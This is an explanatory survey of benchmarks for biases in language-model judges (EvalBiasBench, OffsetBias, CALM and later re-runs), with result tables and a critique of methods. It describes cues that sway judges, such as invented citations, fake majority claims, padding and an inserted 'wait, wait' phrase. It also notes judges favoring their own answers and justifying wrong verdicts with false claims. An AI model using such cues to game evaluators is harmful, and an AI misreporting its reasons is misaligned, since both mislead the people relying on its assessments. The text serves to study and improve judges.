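The score is accuracy, the share of verdicts that pick the good answer. Each judge sees every pair in both orders, which gives 160 verdicts. A judge that guesses scores about 50%, and one that always picks the first answer scores exactly 50%, so a score far below 50% means the judge favors the bad answers. CoBBLEr cannot show this because it has no record of which answers are right.

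The table gives accuracy in percent. The two columns on the right are reward models.

| Bias | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 70B | Auto-J 13B | RM-Mistral 7B | Starling 34B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 91 | 21 | 62 | 12 | 47 | 12 |
| Concreteness | 93 | 61 | 89 | 46 | 100 | 57 |
| Empty reference | 50 | 31 | 65 | 46 | 69 | 85 |
| Content continuation | 100 | 88 | 96 | 71 | 92 | 92 |
| Nested instruction | 92 | 33 | 67 | 38 | 58 | 42 |
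| Familiar knowledge | 96 | 46 | 75 | 21 | 92 | 50 |
| All items | 87 | 45 | 75 | 38 | 75 | 54 |

Length caused the most errors. PandaLM and Llama 2 70B each chose the long, bad answer in all 34 verdicts. Park and colleagues suggest that specialized judges learned this preference from their training data, in which most of the preferred answers came from GPT-4, which tended to write at length.

The four reward models got between 54 and 75% of verdicts right, while the four specialized generative judges got between 18 and 38%. The researchers speculate that reward models did better because their training directly widens the gap between the scores of good and bad answers, whereas generative judges learn to predict words. The models also differ in size, training data and base model, so the comparison is rough. GPT-4o, a general-purpose generative judge, beat every reward model, and Llama 3 70B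 matched the best one.

GPT-4o's one weak spot was empty references, where it did no better than chance. It often preferred an answer that invented the missing material to one that asked the user about it. When Gu and colleagues ran the benchmark on other models, GPT-4-turbo got 65% of the empty-reference verdicts right and a Gemini 2.0 reasoning model got 50%, although both scored about 86% overall. None of these models is recent, so the figures are weak evidence about judges in use in 2026.

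### How precise the scores are

With so few items, luck in the choice of items can move a score considerably. For an accuracy *p* measured on *n* items, an approximate 95% interval is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

A judge that gets half of 80 items right scores 50%, with a margin of error of about 11 points. GPT-4o's margin is about 7 points, which puts its score of 87% in a range from 79 to 94%. Two judges in the middle of the scale need to differ by roughly 15 points before luck is unlikely to explain the gap, or somewhat less if they are compared item by item. The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 is easily large enough, but the four-point gap between two reward models (75% and 71%) is too small.

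On a single bias with 13 items, the margin at 50% grows to 27 points, so the interval runs from 23 to 77%. The simple formula fails near the top of the scale, where it gives an upper limit of 107% for 12 correct answers out of 13. The Wilson interval, which avoids this problem, runs from 67 to 99%. Scores for one bias can therefore identify a judge that nearly always fails, such as PandaLM on length, but they can't rank judges that do moderately well.

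Showing each of the 80 pairs in both orders yields 160 verdicts, but these provide less information than verdicts on 160 different pairs would. Order cannot affect a reward model, so its second verdict on a pair always repeats the first, and its sample size is still 80. A generative judge's two verdicts can differ, but they concern the same two texts. Treating all 160 verdicts as independent would shrink the margin of error at 50% to 8 points, which is too small if a judge tends to be right or wrong about a pair in both orders.

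These margins also leave out the effect of the test's set-up, which can be larger. Mixtral 8x7B got 34% of verdicts right in Park and colleagues' test, but Gu and colleagues' results for the same model average 61% when weighted by the number of verdicts per bias. On empty references alone, its accuracy was 4% in one study and 42% in the other. Llama 3 8B got 51% in both. Both teams removed randomness from the judges' output, so the gaps for Mixtral most likely come from differences in the prompt or in how each team read the replies. An EvalBiasBench score, like a CoBBLEr score, depends on the prompt as well as the model.

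The items have no version without the attractive feature, either. When a judge picks the exaggerated claim about exercise, the score doesn't show whether it would have rejected the same claim without the citation. Park and colleagues open their paper with an example of this contrast, in which a judge rejects an error written in a plain style but accepts it in a more impressive one, but the benchmark doesn't measure it. Because the right answer is known, we can tell that the judge was wrong, but we have to infer why from the pattern across items. This inference is weakest for familiar knowledge, which may be better described as an error than as a bias.

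### Training judges on counterexamples

Park and colleagues built the benchmark partly to test OffsetBias, the training dataset that gives the paper its title. In each of its 8,504 pairs, the bad answer has qualities that judges are biased toward. These pairs are meant to offset what judges have learned from other preference data, where long and polished answers usually win.

The researchers first asked GPT-4 to write wrong answers that displayed a particular bias, but these weren't difficult enough. Asking it for errors worked better, and they settled on two methods.

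The off-topic method pairs a plain, relevant answer with a richer answer to the wrong question. GPT-4 rewrites a request so that it looks similar but means something else, for example changing "ten ways to save energy" to "ten ways to save water". GPT-4 then answers the altered request, while the answer to the original comes from a weaker model or an existing dataset.

In the other method, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus writes an answer with a deliberate fault, such as a false fact or a missing part. One such answer explains how to open an online store but begins by requiring a physical shop. The researchers then discarded pairs that two test judges both got right, because they would learn little from easy pairs. Discarding these pairs and removing faulty answers eliminated about 60% of the generated material.

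To measure the effect of the OffsetBias data, the researchers trained Llama 3 8B as a judge twice, once on about 268,000 existing preference records and once on the same records plus OffsetBias. Accuracy on EvalBiasBench rose from 66 to 85%, a gain too large to be explained by chance. The biggest improvement was on empty references, from 35 to 92%. Accuracy on nested instructions rose from 29 to 50%, which still looks no better than guessing.

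Because the same team wrote the benchmark and the training data, results on other tests are better evidence that the judge improved overall. On the four adversarial parts of LLMBar, a benchmark whose bad answers look good but don't follow the instruction, average accuracy rose from 64% to 76%. Some of this gain may come from training on similar items, since the off-topic method copies how LLMBar's makers built one of those parts. Accuracy also rose from 74% to 78% on human preferences from MT-Bench, which don't resemble the training data in this way.

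The reward model they retrained improved less evenly. Its accuracy on length items doubled from 41 to 82%, but its accuracy on familiar knowledge fell from 92 to 58%, or from 11 of 12 items correct to 7. With so few items, that drop could be partly due to chance. The retraining data could also have contributed, since the researchers warn that a collection of counterexamples introduces a bias in the opposite direction. They recommend the dataset only as a supplement to other preference data.

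## CALM and its twelve biases

Unlike EvalBiasBench, CALM (Comprehensive Assessment of Language Model Judge Biases) shows a judge each pair both with and without the cue. Ye and colleagues released it in October 2024 and presented it at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025. They call the method "attack-and-detect". It needs human raters only for one check of the rewritten answers, so it is easy to repeat on new judges.

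### Twelve cues

| Bias | Cue | Who writes the cue | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | The two answers swap places | Fixed template | 439 |
| Verbosity | Redundant sentences in the worse answer | GPT-4-Turbo | 500 |
| Compassion fade | Model names instead of "Assistant A" and "Assistant B" | Fixed template | 439 |
| Bandwagon | A claim that 60, 70, 80 or 90% of people prefer one answer | Fixed template | 150 |
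| Distraction | A remark that one assistant loves pasta and foreign desserts | Fixed template | 439 |
| Fallacy oversight | Illogical reasoning in the better answer | GPT-4-Turbo | 500 |
| Authority | An invented book, web address or famous source | GPT-4-Turbo | 150 |
| Sentiment | A cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone | GPT-4-Turbo | 500 |
| Diversity | A note giving one assistant's "true identity", e.g. female or refugee | Fixed template | 150 |
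| Chain of thought | An instruction to solve the question before judging | Fixed template | 439 |
| Self-enhancement | The judge wrote the answer itself | No added text | 150 |
| Refinement awareness | The conversation in which a model improved its answer | The judge, after a fixed request | 500 |

CALM took eight of these biases from CoBBLEr, Zheng and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues, but left out beauty bias. Verbosity bias is another name for length bias.

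Chain of thought, in which a model reasons step by step before it answers, is an odd entry among the twelve biases because a judge that changes its verdict after reasoning has probably improved. Ye and colleagues therefore measure whether the judge's accuracy rises.

### Better and worse answers

CALM draws its items from three datasets. The fact-related set has 500 questions with a definite answer: 300 maths problems from GSM8K and MATH, and 200 science questions from ScienceQA. GPT-4-Turbo received each question with its official answer and wrote two new answers. The instructions required the better one to be accurate, coherent, clear, complete and satisfying to the user. The worse one had to be just as accurate, complete and long, but lack coherence, clarity and "user satisfaction".

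Both answers therefore reach the right result and differ only in presentation. For the dot product of (−3, 5) and (−2, 1), the better answer states the rule and applies it to get 11, while the worse one also gets 11 but explains it in terms of "top numbers" and "bottom numbers". Ye and colleagues use this set for verbosity, fallacy oversight and sentiment, the tests in which GPT-4-Turbo rewrites a whole answer.

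GPT-4-Turbo did not always follow its instructions. One item asks whether "laughter" belongs on a dictionary page with the guide words "lever" and "litter". The better answer correctly says no, but it wrongly places "laughter" after "litter" instead of before "lever". Claude-3.5 missed the mistake and called both answers accurate.

The alignment set consists of 439 DPO preference pairs, in which the chosen answer counts as the better one. Ye and colleagues drew 100 pairs from each of five sources and filtered out 61. Most of the tests on this set don't change the answers' wording, and the authority test only adds a citation to the end of an answer. Lukassen and colleagues later noticed that the better answer always comes first in CALM's data.

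The refinement-aware set has 500 questions on general knowledge, the humanities and the social sciences, taken from CommonsenseQA, TruthfulQA and the question site Quora. The judge answers each question, revises its answer in response to the request "Please polish this answer to make it better and more complete", and then scores its own work. The set therefore contains no ready-made pairs.

The tests differ in their number of items, as the table shows, so they also differ in precision. A robustness rate of 0.8 has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points with 439 items and 6 with 150. For sentiment, Ye and colleagues report 500 items, but Lukassen and colleagues list 150 in the released data.

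### Guidelines for the rewrites

Ye and colleagues call their rewriting method "principle-guided modification". They give GPT-4-Turbo an answer and a short list of rules about what to change and what to leave alone.

Under the padding rules, GPT-4-Turbo must add sentences that are "relevant to the topic but semantically redundant", without adding information or changing the style. The published example doesn't fully follow these rules, because the padded version of the dot-product answer contains phrases such as "ya know?" that the original lacks. A judge may still reject the padded answer because of this slang, which would make the judge look resistant to length.

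To test for fallacy oversight, CALM prompts GPT-4-Turbo to make the reasoning "as convoluted and incorrect as possible" while keeping the conclusion, and not to point out the errors. The test is crude because a judge that notices complete nonsense may still overlook a single false step in an otherwise sound argument, which is the more common problem in practice.

To test for sentiment bias, CALM prompts GPT-4-Turbo to rewrite an answer in the tone of one of the four emotions while keeping the same content, length and conclusion. GPT-4-Turbo does this for each emotion, rewriting the better answer and the worse one separately.

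The invented citations follow three patterns. The first is a book reference with a random surname, a year between 1990 and 2024, a title related to the topic and a page number. The second is a web address built from keywords, such as "www.globalpoverty.com/extreme-poverty/world-bank-data/find=poverty-reduction.html". The third is a claim that a real and very famous politician or scientist gave the answer in an interview on the topic.

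Five students with expertise in language processing and bias detection checked the rewrites, but not the citations. Each student judged every rewrite on whether it showed the intended bias while keeping the essential information, and on whether it was free of other biases. A rewrite passed if at least three of the five approved.

| Rewrite | Shows the intended bias | No unintended bias |
|---|---|---|
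| Padding | 100% | 92.8% |
| Broken reasoning | 98.6% | 90.2% |
| Emotional tone, better answer | 98.6–99.6% | 93.0–96.8% |
| Emotional tone, worse answer | 98.4–100% | 94.4–97.4% |

The check supports the claim that the cues are present. It is weaker evidence that nothing else changed. Raters looked for additional biases and, by majority vote, found them in 3 to 10% of rewrites. That test is also narrower than asking whether an angry answer is still as clear and helpful as the original.

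### From verdicts to scores

The judge runs twice on each original prompt and once on the perturbed prompt, at a temperature of 0.7. This gives three verdicts per item: *y* for the original, *y*ʳ for the repetition and *ŷ* for the perturbed prompt. In the formulas below, *n* is the number of items, *R* is the answer known to be better, and match(*a*, *b*) is 1 if *a* = *b* and 0 otherwise.

| Measure | Formula | Reading |
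|---|---|---|
| Robustness rate (RR) | Σ match(*y*, *ŷ*) / *n* | Share of verdicts that survive the cue |
| Consistency rate (CR) | Σ match(*y*, *y*ʳ) / *n* | Share of verdicts that survive a plain repetition |
| Original accuracy | Σ match(*y*, *R*) / *n* | Share of correct verdicts without the cue |
| Hacked accuracy | Σ match(*ŷ*, *R*) / *n* | Share of correct verdicts with the cue |
| Error rate, self-enhancement | *s*(self) / *s*(other) − 1 | How far the judge's score for its own answer exceeds other judges' scores for it |
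| Error rate, refinement awareness | *s*(history) / *s*(refined) − 1 | How far a refined answer's score rises when the judge sees how it came about |

The error rates use scores (*s*) from 1 to 10 because Ye and colleagues found these two biases hard to test with pairs. For chain of thought, they report the gain in accuracy from step-by-step reasoning as a fraction of the original accuracy.

RR should be read alongside CR. If a judge has an RR of 0.85 and a CR of 0.86, the cue had almost no effect, because repeating the original prompt would have changed about as many verdicts. An appendix to the ICLR version defines a "Bias Impact Score" as CR minus RR, which Lukassen and colleagues call the excess.

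For fallacy oversight, Ye and colleagues count a changed verdict as correct, so the "robustness rate" is the share of verdicts that changed. A high score means that the judge noticed the broken reasoning. The appendix subtracts this rate from CR, even though CR is the share of verdicts that did not change.

### Robustness of the six judges

Ye and colleagues tested six models that were widely used in 2024. ChatGPT here means GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude-3.5 is Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and GLM-4 and Qwen2 are Chinese models from Zhipu AI and Alibaba, respectively. Higher numbers are better in every row.

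| Test | ChatGPT | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4o | GLM-4 | Claude-3.5 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fact-related set* | | | | | | |
| Verbosity | 0.900 | 0.915 | 0.977 | 0.887 | 0.952 | 0.884 |
| Fallacy oversight | 0.917 | 0.969 | 0.984 | 0.979 | 0.985 | 0.935 |
| Sentiment | 0.804 | 0.653 | 0.699 | 0.679 | 0.660 | 0.651 |
| CR | 0.998 | 0.990 | 0.998 | 0.970 | 0.999 | 0.994 |
| *Alignment set* | | | | | | |
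| Position | 0.566 | 0.818 | 0.776 | 0.781 | 0.832 | 0.760 |
| Compassion fade | 0.862 | 0.858 | 0.868 | 0.835 | 0.875 | 0.877 |
| Bandwagon | 0.688 | 0.638 | 0.791 | 0.690 | 0.610 | 0.710 |
| Authority | 0.662 | 0.846 | 0.787 | 0.796 | 0.865 | 0.779 |
| Distraction | 0.713 | 0.729 | 0.790 | 0.814 | 0.878 | 0.785 |
| Diversity | 0.679 | 0.855 | 0.814 | 0.788 | 0.914 | 0.826 |
| CR | 0.906 | 0.856 | 0.925 | 0.884 | 0.915 | 0.904 |

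ChatGPT was the weakest judge on most of the alignment tests. Its position score was 0.566, barely above the 0.5 that a coin toss would produce. Claude-3.5 scored highest of the six models on five of the nine tests but lowest on the bandwagon test, where a claim about majority opinion changed 39% of its verdicts. Ye and colleagues conclude that no model is the best judge overall and that users should choose one according to the bias that matters for their task.

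Some low scores largely reflect verdicts that change when the judge simply repeats the evaluation, which CR measures. GPT-4-Turbo scored 0.846 for authority, tested on the alignment set, and 0.915 for verbosity, tested on the fact-related set. Repetition alone flipped 14% of its verdicts on the alignment set but only 1% on the fact-related set, so fake citations added about one percentage point of flips and padding added 7.5. By the same comparison, model names changed no judge's flip rate by more than 6 points, and identity notes had almost no effect on GPT-4-Turbo or Claude-3.5.

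These biases also persisted despite an explicit warning. In CALM, the judge's standard instructions are to avoid position bias, ignore the answers' length, favor no assistant's name and be as objective as possible. ChatGPT evidently still favored answers in a particular position. The judge is also instructed to reward "depth" and "level of detail", which conflicts with ignoring length when one answer is longer.

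Ye and colleagues gave the best robustness rate as "only 0.86" in the abstract of a workshop version. Claude-3.5 has the highest average of the six judges, 0.84 across the nine scores above. Such an average is little help in choosing a judge, because it combines a score of 0.985 with one of 0.610.

### Emotional tone

All judges except ChatGPT scored between 0.65 and 0.70 for sentiment. These scores average two very different situations, as the robustness rates by tone show. Each rate is the mean of the six judges.

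| Tone | Added to the better answer | Added to the worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Sad | 0.36 | 0.94 |
| Angry | 0.36 | 0.95 |
| Fearful | 0.34 | 0.95 |

Claude-3.5 kept 97% of its verdicts when the emotion was in the worse answer and 35% when it was in the better one, so its average of 0.660 is far from both. Because the judges shifted away from the emotional answer in both cases, Ye and colleagues reasonably conclude that models tend to prefer neutral text. They identify fear as the most harmful emotion, but its effect is only about two points larger than that of sadness or anger.

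The size of the effect depends partly on how GPT-4-Turbo wrote the pairs. The better answer is better only in its presentation, which an angry or fearful rewrite can spoil. In the dictionary example, Claude-3.5 first chose the better answer. After GPT-4-Turbo rewrote that answer to include "It's common sense" and "Get it right!", Claude-3.5 switched to the other one and explained that the confrontational tone might put some users off, a judgment many human readers would share.

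### Varying the strength and form of a cue

Ye and colleagues also varied several cues to see what makes them stronger.

**Number of answers.** With three or four answers to choose from, most judges' position scores fell below 0.5. Ye and colleagues take this to mean that position bias grows with the number of answers. But part of the fall comes from the scoring. They rotated the answers through different orders and counted the judge as inconsistent if its choice changed in any of them. A judge with no position bias that picks its favorite answer 90% of the time would score 0.82 with two orders, 0.73 with three and 0.66 with four. The actual scores were lower than this, so position bias may well have grown too, but measuring by how much would require a baseline in which judges see the same prompt repeatedly, with three and four answers. The printed prompts for these tests also still refer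 to "two AI assistants", which may also have lowered the scores.

More verdicts flipped as GPT-4-Turbo added more padding to the worse answer. Some judges favored longer answers, while others penalized very long ones. A judge that penalizes very long answers can still get a high verbosity score in the main test, because GPT-4-Turbo pads only the worse answer there, so penalizing length leads to the right verdict.

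**Size of the majority.** Claiming that 60% of people prefer an answer was about as persuasive as claiming 90%, even though a larger majority should be more persuasive. The mean robustness rate was 0.68 at 60% and 0.70 at 90%. Claude-3.5 even flipped more often at 60% (a robustness rate of 0.563) than at 90% (0.627), but with 150 items this difference could be due to chance. The judges seem to have reacted more to the existence of a majority than to its size. In CoBBLEr, however, ChatGPT stopped following the crowd when the claimed share was zero, so the number can matter.

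**Citation format.** Web addresses swayed every judge less than books or famous names did. The mean robustness rate was 0.82 for web addresses, 0.78 for books and 0.77 for famous names. Ye and colleagues suggest this is because web addresses are short and models see many of them in training, but they did not test this. Another possible explanation is that the invented addresses look implausible.

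**Irrelevant remarks and identities.** Judges were slightly less robust to the remark about pasta when it concerned the better answer (0.77) than when it concerned the worse one (0.80), but the order was reversed for Claude-3.5. For the six identities, the mean rates all lie between 0.80 and 0.83. Ye and colleagues report a stronger sensitivity to "female" and "refugee", but differences this small don't support a ranking of groups. The test also doesn't include a neutral note, such as one mentioning a profession, so it can't show whether judges react to the group or to any added sentence.

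### Own answers, refined answers and step-by-step reasoning

The results for self-enhancement and refinement awareness are average scores out of 10.

| Judge | Own answer, scored by itself | Own answer, scored by others | Error rate | Refined answer | Refined answer with history | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 5.21 | 6.25 | −16.6% | 5.23 | 4.94 | −5.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 6.98 | 6.38 | +9.4% | 8.31 | 8.45 | +1.7% |
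| GPT-4o | 7.01 | 6.48 | +8.2% | 7.44 | 7.20 | −3.2% |
| GLM-4 | 6.55 | 6.32 | +3.6% | 7.64 | 7.73 | +1.2% |
| Claude-3.5 | 7.04 | 6.68 | +5.4% | 7.51 | 7.68 | +2.2% |
| Qwen2 | 7.64 | 7.01 | +9.0% | 7.29 | 7.39 | +1.4% |

Five of the six judges scored their own answers higher than the other judges did, although the prompt did not say who had written them. Ye and colleagues advise against using the same model to write and to judge answers. The advice is sensible, but the error rate does not isolate self-preference. A judge that gives every model high scores would have a positive error rate without favoring itself. ChatGPT's error rate of −16.6% could likewise mean that it is a harsh judge. Separating self-preference from general leniency or harshness would also require comparing how each judge scores other models' answers.

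These figures depend on the version of the paper. In the first version, Ye and colleagues took absolute values, so a judge that marked itself down looked the same as one that marked itself up. The scores also differed between versions. GPT-4-Turbo's error rate rose from 1.2% in the first version to 9.4% in the ICLR version, while Qwen2's fell from 16.1% to 9.0%. The robustness rates are identical in both.

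Refinement awareness had a small effect in both directions. The version with history includes the first draft and the request to improve it, so a change of 1 or 2% could come from the additional text rather than from the judge knowing that the answer was refined.

All six judges scored higher when they solved the question first, with relative gains in accuracy from 0.8% (GPT-4-Turbo) to 7.0% (GLM-4). GLM-4 went from about 64% to 69% correct, or some 20 more items out of 439. GPT-4-Turbo got two or three more items right, which is too few to count as an improvement.

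### Do closely matched answers make a judge easier to sway?

Every judge had a lower average robustness rate on the alignment set than on the fact-related set. Ye and colleagues suggest that the answers in the alignment set are closer in quality, so a weaker bias can change the verdict. This is plausible, since a large difference in quality should be harder for a bias to override.

The robustness rates are poor evidence for it, though, because Ye and colleagues tested no bias on both sets. They tested padding, broken reasoning and emotional tone only on the fact-related set, and fake majorities, citations and swapped positions only on the alignment set. The difference in scores could therefore come from the cues as easily as from the answers.

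Subtracting ordinary inconsistency, as the paper's Bias Impact Score does, also changes the results. By that score, four of the six judges were more biased on the fact-related set than on the alignment set. Claude-3.5, for example, averages 0.133 on the fact-related set and 0.086 on the alignment set. The number of judges rises to five if fallacy oversight is left out, since the subtraction makes little sense for that bias. Emotional tone accounts for most of the difference between the sets.

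The consistency rates are better evidence. When Ye and colleagues repeated a prompt unchanged, the judges reversed between 0 and 3% of their verdicts on the fact-related set and between 7 and 14% on the alignment set. This suggests that many alignment pairs are close calls for the judges. Testing whether a cue mainly flips the verdicts on these pairs would require applying the same cue to both sets, or comparing flips on pairs with stable and unstable verdicts.

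### Biases that judges state and biases they do not

Under CALM's instructions, the judge gives a short explanation before its verdict. Ye and colleagues use these explanations to distinguish explicit biases, where the judge gives the cue as a reason, from implicit ones, where the cue changes the verdict but the explanation never mentions it. (Koo and colleagues use "implicit" differently, for biases that appear without any added text.) A developer could find an explicit bias by reading the judge's explanations but would need an experiment to find an implicit one.

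Ye and colleagues illustrate the distinction between explicit and implicit biases with cases that don't fit it well. Their example of an explicit bias is authority. ChatGPT compared two answers about global poverty and first preferred the more detailed one. After a web address invented by GPT-4-Turbo was added to the other answer, ChatGPT switched to that answer and praised it for "citing specific statistics from the World Bank". Ye and colleagues say that ChatGPT used the fake reference to justify its choice, but the World Bank statistics were in the answer from the start, and ChatGPT's explanation doesn't mention the web address. If the address caused the switch, this looks more like an implicit bias.

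Refinement awareness is the CALM paper's example of an implicit bias. GPT-4o scored an answer about where a man might need to dig a well. It gave the answer 6 points before refinement, 7 after it, and 8 when it also saw the conversation history. Its explanations for the 7 and the 8 are much alike, and neither mentions the refinement as a reason. However, over the whole dataset, GPT-4o gave refined answers slightly lower scores when it saw the history (7.20 instead of 7.44). The one-point rise on this single item, at a temperature of 0.7, may be chance.

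The bandwagon example is even stranger. GPT-4-Turbo compared two descriptions of fresh bread, a short one from Assistant A and a longer one from Assistant B that mentions butter and the aroma in the kitchen. It first chose A. When the prompt claimed that 70% of people preferred B, it chose B and wrote that "many people would agree". But its explanation for the first verdict praises A for the butter and the aroma, which are in B's answer. Either GPT-4-Turbo mixed up the two answers or the published example prints them in the wrong order. In both cases, it favored the longer description from the start and changed only the letter it chose.

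To classify a bias as explicit or implicit, researchers would have to count how often the explanations for flipped verdicts mention the cue. A mention would still not prove that the cue caused the flip, because judges' explanations can be unreliable. Park and colleagues' judges, for example, justified wrong verdicts with false claims about the text.

In a related experiment, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude-3.5 received a list of eight biases with descriptions and had to name the one present in each prompt.

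| Bias in the prompt | Named by GPT-4-Turbo | Named by Claude-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Distraction | 100% | 100% |
| Bandwagon | 100% | 92% |
| Sentiment | 96% | 72% |
| Verbosity | 90% | 100% |
| Authority | 84% | 84% |
| Fallacy oversight | 52% | 46% |
| Compassion fade | 48% | 96% |
| Diversity | 46% | 96% |

Ye and colleagues propose running such a check as a filter before the actual judging. They report results only for prompts that contain a bias, so it's unclear how often the filter would raise a false alarm. This is a concern for Claude-3.5, which never answered that a prompt was free of bias. Recognizing a cue also doesn't protect a judge from it. Claude-3.5 identified 92% of the bandwagon prompts when asked to look for bias, but it still changed more of its verdicts than any other judge when a prompt claimed that a majority preferred one answer.

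## CALM's biases in newer judges

CALM's six judges wrote a short explanation and then a verdict. Reasoning models, which became widespread in 2025, work through a problem at length before they answer. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), Wang, Lou and colleagues tested whether this makes a judge harder to sway. In October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues repeated most of CALM's tests on that year's judges and corrected several faults in CALM's data.

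### Reasoning models in 2025

Wang and colleagues tested four of CALM's biases: bandwagon, authority, position and distraction. They compared each of two reasoning models with a model from the same family that doesn't reason at length. They paired DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and Llama 3.3 70B with R1-70B, a smaller reasoning model that DeepSeek derived from it. They also tested GPT-4o.

The models judged preference pairs from four of CALM's sources and answered ten-option multiple-choice questions in maths, chemistry, history and psychology. The multiple-choice results are only indirect evidence about judges, because the models were answering the questions themselves rather than judging other answers.

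Adding a sentence claiming that most people favored the wrong answer greatly reduced accuracy on the preference pairs. On the worst-affected set, R1's accuracy fell from 73% to 37% and V3's from 70% to 25%. The paper's matched comparisons suggest that reasoning models are more robust than other models, although the paper concludes that they are not. In seven of eight cases, the reasoning model kept more of its verdicts than its counterpart. GPT-4o obscures this difference because it was the most robust model of all but has no reasoning counterpart in the study. Reasoning also seemed to help against irrelevant remarks. When the remark concerned the right answer, R1 lost 12 points of accuracy on the same set of preference pairs and V3 lost 30.

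Wang and colleagues also conclude that reasoning models are more robust on factual questions. This is true of R1, but R1-70B kept fewer of its answers than Llama 3.3 in all four subjects when a majority favored a wrong option. R1 may have been more robust because it knew more. Without any cue, it answered at least 92% of the maths questions correctly, compared with at most 60% for V3, and a model that can solve a problem is probably less likely to abandon the answer. R1-70B's figures are also erratic. Its accuracy on psychology without a cue was 71 to 75% in three tests and about 9% in the fourth, roughly what guessing among ten options would give.

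### Superficial reflection bias

On the preference pairs, the DeepSeek models tended to pick whichever answer came last. On one set, R1 was right 85% of the time when the better answer came last and 60% when it came first. Wang and colleagues suspect this comes from the training data, where long deliberation usually precedes a final answer, so models learn to treat later text as more considered. When they tested this by inserting "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two answers, the models favored the later answer more strongly. The paper calls this superficial reflection bias, because a phrase that only imitates reflection can change the verdict.

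The evidence that reasoning causes this bias is weak. V3 favored the last answer more strongly than R1 did on all four preference sets. On the set just mentioned, V3 was right in 93% of cases when the better answer came last and in 39% when it came first. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that V3 behaves similarly and point to training data that the DeepSeek models share. Testing an equally long phrase about something else would also help, since any interruption between the answers might draw attention to the second one.

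### Warnings, examples and self-reflection

Wang and colleagues then tried three additions to the prompt. The first is a warning that covers all four biases, with advice such as checking an expert's claim instead of trusting it. The second is a set of worked examples, five for each bias. The third is a request that the model check its own reasoning for bias, without naming any particular one. The table shows the average accuracy of the five models on one preference set and on the chemistry questions.

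| Cue and dataset | No cue | Cue | Cue and warning | Cue and self-reflection | Cue and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, preference pairs | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Majority, chemistry | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Authority, preference pairs | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Authority, chemistry | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

The paper reports these results as gains over the accuracy with the cue, for example 27 points for worked examples against a claimed majority. But in two of the four rows, the cue did not lower accuracy on average, so there was no average loss to recover. In the first row, the warning restored accuracy to its original level. The examples raised it ten points above that level, so they must also have improved the models' judging in another way. Testing the additions on prompts without a cue would show how much of each gain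 is unrelated to bias.

The averages also conceal large differences between models. With examples, Llama 3.3's accuracy on chemistry under a claimed majority rose from 43 to 81%, while GPT-4o's fell from 43 to 30%. Wang and colleagues recommend self-reflection for reasoning models in particular, but on chemistry it raised accuracy by about the same average amount for reasoning and non-reasoning models, at 8 points against a majority and 16 against an authority.

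### Changes to CALM in the 2026 re-run

Lukassen and colleagues tested 15 judges, seven of which were LLMs. CALM had already tested two of the seven as judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The other five date from 2026: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B.

The remaining eight are typed decision models (TDMs). A TDM receives a question with a fixed set of allowed answers and returns a probability for each one, without writing any text. Its verdict is the answer with the highest probability. Many TDMs are language models retrained for this purpose. Perplexity Decider, for example, is Qwen3.8-27B with a component that outputs probabilities in place of text.

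The re-run covers nine of CALM's twelve biases. It leaves out chain of thought, self-enhancement and refinement awareness because they concern a judge's own reasoning or answers, and a TDM writes neither. Each judge received 13,251 perturbed prompts once and 972 original prompts twice.

While preparing these prompts, the researchers found several weaknesses in CALM's data and design.

| CALM | Re-run | Reason for the change |
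|---|---|---|
| The better answer always comes first in the released data | It comes first in half of the items | A judge that favors the first place would look accurate |
| Only the worse answer gets padding, and the published examples put citations and majorities there too | Padding and citations go on each answer in turn | A cue may also put a judge off an answer |
| Most released citations seem to belong to other items | GPT-4-Turbo writes new ones with CALM's prompts | A citation should fit its answer |
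| No neutral identity note | A note says that one assistant is a software engineer | This shows the effect of adding any note |
| One consistency rate per dataset | One per test, over the same prompts as the robustness rate | Some items produce more random flips than others |

The citations were apparently mixed up after GPT-4-Turbo wrote them. If Ye and colleagues used the same file for their experiments, CALM's authority scores partly measure how judges react to a source on the wrong subject. A judge that ignores a book about astronomy cited under an answer about cooking might still be swayed by a fake citation that fits the answer.

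Lukassen and colleagues also had to choose details that CALM's paper doesn't specify. When they tell the judge that a majority prefers one answer, it is always the worse one. In the compassion-fade test, they give the worse answer the name of a strong recent model, such as Claude Opus 5.5, and the better answer the name of an old one, such as Llama-2-7B. A judge influenced by the models' reputations should then make more mistakes.

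### The excess

To separate a cue's effect from random flips, Lukassen and colleagues subtract the robustness rate (RR) from the consistency rate (CR). The result is the excess:

*E* = (1 − RR) − (1 − CR) = CR − RR

To see how well this isolates the cue, suppose that the cue changes the verdict on a share *q* of the prompts and chance changes it on a share *r*. There are only two possible verdicts, so if both act on the same prompt, the second change undoes the first. A verdict therefore differs from the original only when exactly one of them acts. If the two are independent,

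1 − RR = *q*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *q*)*r*

1 − CR = *r*

*E* = *q*(1 − 2*r*) = *q*(2CR − 1)

If chance changes 10 of a judge's 100 verdicts and a cue independently changes 20, chance reverses about 2 of the cue's changes and changes about 8 of the other 80 verdicts. About 26 verdicts then differ in all, and subtracting the 10 chance changes leaves an excess of 16, less than the true 20. Even without independence, the excess *E* is *q* − 2*s*, where *q* is the share of verdicts the cue changes and *s* is the share of prompts on which both the cue and chance act. Because *s* can't be negative, the excess can understate the cue's effect but not overstate it, provided that chance flips as many verdicts on the perturbed prompts as on the repeated ones.

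For fallacy oversight, where the verdict should change, the excess is RR + CR − 1. This is the share of broken answers, beyond chance, that did not change the judge's verdict.

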